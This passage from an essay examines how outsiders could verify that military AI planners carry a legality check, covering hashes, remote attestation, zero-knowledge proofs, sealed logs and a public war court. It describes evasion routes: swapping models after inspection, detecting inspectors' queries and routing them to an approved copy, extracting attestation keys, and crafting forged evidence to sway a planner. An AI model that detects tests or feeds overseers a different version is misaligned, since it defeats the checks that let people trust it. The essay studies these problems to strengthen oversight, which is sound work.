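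The directive does deal with altered models. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. If a later version's algorithms, missions or targets differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the officials must approve that version at both stages again. An inspector with access to these approvals could compare the version in the field with the approved one. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, such as the fuel planner, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior approvals.

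The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest available to outsiders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system itself. That could bring targeting software under the directive, though probably not a fuel schedule.

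Outsiders also know little about how the Pentagon applies the existing rules. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons have gone through the reviews. It also reports that the June memorandum reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements.

The memorandum requires contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). A supplier might breach such a clause if its planner had a legality check that stopped work during an unlawful war. An inspector enforcing the clause would look for the check in order to have it removed.

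### What auditors can see

An outside auditor of an AI developer can examine the model, the training methods and the test results, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The audit could establish that a legality check exists and how it behaves before delivery. After delivery, the auditor sees no more than the developer does, and Anthropic told a court that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The army may also have added its own instructions, documents or training.

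General laws on AI often exclude military uses. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not apply to national defence, as Roscini notes, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

A legislature's auditors can get more access. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published a review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. It surveyed 10 officials building them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

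Ten projects are too few to show what the other 290 are like, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, an official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a system probably won't be able to tell an auditor two years later which version is running.

### Proving which model is running

Inspectors can identify a model with a cryptographic hash function, which turns the billions of numbers that make up the model into a short code. Changing even one number changes the code. The examiner records the code when she tests the model, and an inspector later computes it again from the army's copy. If the codes match, the files are the same. But the army could keep that file on a disk and use a different one to answer its officers. The planner's instructions and reference documents also affect its verdicts, so the inspector would need codes for those too, including intelligence files that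 change every day.

Remote attestation lets an inspector check from a distance which software a machine has loaded. A protected part of the processor measures the software as it starts and signs the result with a secret key, and the inspector verifies the signature. She has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases the ones used for attestation. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. Chipmakers mostly do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine, and here the army under inspection has that access.

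Zero-knowledge proofs can replace some of this trust. The army could use one to show that a particular answer came from a model with a particular fingerprint, without revealing the model or the request. But these proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers have since made such proofs faster, but each still takes far more computing than the answer itself.

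An inspector with no access to the hardware could send the same questions to the army's system and to a reference copy, then test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The army could cheat by recognising the inspector's questions and sending them to the approved model, while sending its officers' questions to another. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way when it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

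These methods examine only a system that the army has chosen to show, so none of them can rule out a second planner elsewhere that has no check.

### Sealed records

A log that nobody outside the army reads until later avoids some of the secrecy problem. The planner would record each request, the evidence it had, its verdict and any decision by a human to overrule it. Each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain. Every evening the army would deposit the latest hash, which reveals nothing about its plans, with a court or a parliamentary committee. Judges who opened the log years later could use the hashes to check whether anyone had altered it since the deposit, but not whether the entries were true or whether staff had done the most revealing work without the planner.

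Of all these instruments, a log best preserves the facts needed to judge the verdicts. The US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would require more limited records. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and that the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft lists "international law" separately from "the law of armed conflict" among the rules such systems must follow, so on a literal reading it includes the ban on the use of force. But a record of why a weapon chose a building would not show why the army was in that country. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the office that would have to test these systems.

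A sealed log is only useful if someone can open it against the government's wishes. American judges have handled secret surveillance applications in a special court since the late 1970s, so courts can review secret material. But judges may defer too readily to the government. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in the crash, without reading the report. The declassified report, which one victim's daughter found in 2000, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

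A legislative committee has a different weakness, because members of the governing party may not want to find out that their leaders started an unlawful war. The law could set a date in advance for opening each log entry, perhaps five years after it was written, and let only a judge who had read the log postpone the opening.

### Inspecting a rival's systems

States already accept part of the principle. In a December 2024 resolution that Roscini quotes, the UN General Assembly recalled that international law, including the Charter, applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. But states would find it much harder to let a rival inspect the software.

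The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces. AI models are harder to inspect than missiles, which are large, few in number and slow to replace. An army can copy a model in minutes and swap it as soon as the inspectors leave, and the machine they want to examine may also hold the army's war plans.

Nuclear negotiators have worked on a similar secrecy problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to check whether a closed container held plutonium from weapons. The equipment would have shown only a green or red light, to keep the warhead design secret. The governments never put it into use. A comparable device could show an inspector only whether a model matched an agreed fingerprint, but each side would suspect the other of rigging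 it to cheat or spy.

Even a trusted device could not verify the verdicts, since two enemies running the same approved model could both get "lawful". In peacetime, rivals could exchange their AI planners' answers to an agreed set of invented crises, which would reveal differences such as the threshold each uses for an armed attack. But the answers would also help an enemy work out what forged evidence would make a planner stop. A cautious army would therefore refuse to take part, or submit answers from a version it never meant to use. Rivals could perhaps confirm that a few named systems contained a legality check, but probably not much more.

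### A public verdict that binds no weapon

Much of this difficulty comes from putting the judgement inside a secret military system. A public body could assess the war rather than the machines. In *The Prevention of Unjust Wars*, McMahan proposes a court that would tell soldiers and citizens, during a war or even before it began, whether the war was just.

In McMahan's plan, philosophers would first work out a better account of when war is justified. Experts would then turn it into a short code of prohibitions and permissions, and the court would apply the code to each side's war separately. He would prefer an official court, perhaps a chamber of the ICJ, but he does not expect states to consent to one. So he suggests that lawyers, philosophers, retired officers and people who worked on the Rwanda and Yugoslavia tribunals meet to write the code and set up an unofficial court.

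The court would open cases itself, invite submissions from both sides and publish its reasons. It would decide by majority vote, and soldiers could see from a close vote that the question was hard. It might rule only that a war is "unjust" or "not unjust", much as a criminal court finds a defendant guilty or not guilty, and it could rule against both sides. It would revise its ruling if the war changed, for instance if a defender reached its goal and kept fighting for something else.

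McMahan's court would rule on whether a war is just, which is a different question from whether it is lawful. McMahan argues in *Laws of War* that the two must diverge for now, although the long-term aim is to bring them closer together. A court using his code might have approved NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, even though most lawyers think the Charter prohibited it. A body that assessed lawfulness could keep his procedure but apply the Charter instead of his code. It would face the same disputes over armed groups and imminence as a programmer but, unlike the fuel planner, it could give a separate answer for each reading of the law.

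Such a court would have serious trouble getting the facts, because governments mislead their own citizens about wars and would mislead judges too. McMahan doubts that the court could accept secret evidence, because its authority would depend on reasoning that anyone could examine. He would give it a research staff of specialists in each region, and argues that the court needs only to be more reliable than the governments at war. His argument seems right for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, where the important facts were public, but it is less convincing when a government says that its spies have discovered an imminent attack. A court that could find only "unjust" or "not unjust" might then choose "not unjust" because it was unsure. A body applying the law should instead require the attacker to prove its claim of self-defence, since in *Oil Platforms* the ICJ expected the United States to prove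 that Iran had attacked it.

Another objection is that a careful ruling gives an aggressor time to advance, though a quick one may be wrong. A government could also stall by asking for longer to prepare its case. McMahan accepts that the court would have to compromise between speed and care, but he points out that people already hold leaders responsible for decisions to go to war made under the same pressure. Such a court could work for a war with a long build-up, such as Iraq in 2003, but the raid on Caracas was over before any court could have met.

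The court would have no power to enforce its rulings, and McMahan does not want it to punish soldiers for taking part in an unjust war. There would be too many of them for fair trials, their governments would not hand them over, and a mistaken ruling would lead to innocent people being punished. He expects the court to work by appealing to conscience. Some soldiers would refuse to fight, some citizens would withdraw their support, and leaders who expected this might decide against war. The cases of Pfaff and Watada give little reason to expect many refusals, though neither man had a court's ruling to point to.

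Automation would weaken this mechanism, as McMahan warns in an appendix on robots. He adds that he knew of no proposal for making robots usable in just wars but not in unjust ones. A legality check is one such proposal. Even without a check, a public ruling could influence the officers who remain, the staff of AI companies, and foreign governments deciding whether to keep selling software to the attacker.

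States or other interests might also capture the court. McMahan would choose judges from varied national and religious backgrounds without asking governments to approve them, and would make them step aside from cases involving their own countries. But someone has to appoint and pay them, and the experts who volunteer to found such a court may already share a view of war. McMahan expects the court to earn trust as people come to agree with its past rulings, as most now agree about Vietnam. That could take decades, and a respected court would influence the later consensus that is supposed to show it was right.

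AI could help most by reducing the delay. Within hours, a model could gather and translate both governments' public statements, set out the dated evidence and draft an answer under each reading of the law. The body could run several models and swap the countries' names to look for the uneven treatment that researchers have found. It could also publish the file, the instructions and every answer so that anyone could repeat the exercise. Outsiders would then have the check, the model and the grounds for the verdict, which are the three things the inspector wanted.

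Publishing all this is risky, because a government could test its arguments on the same models and fill the public record with material that favours its side. Human judges should therefore sign the verdict and take responsibility for it. They would make mistakes too, but a mistaken verdict would not switch off a country's air defences or leave its convoys without fuel, though an army could just as easily ignore a correct verdict.
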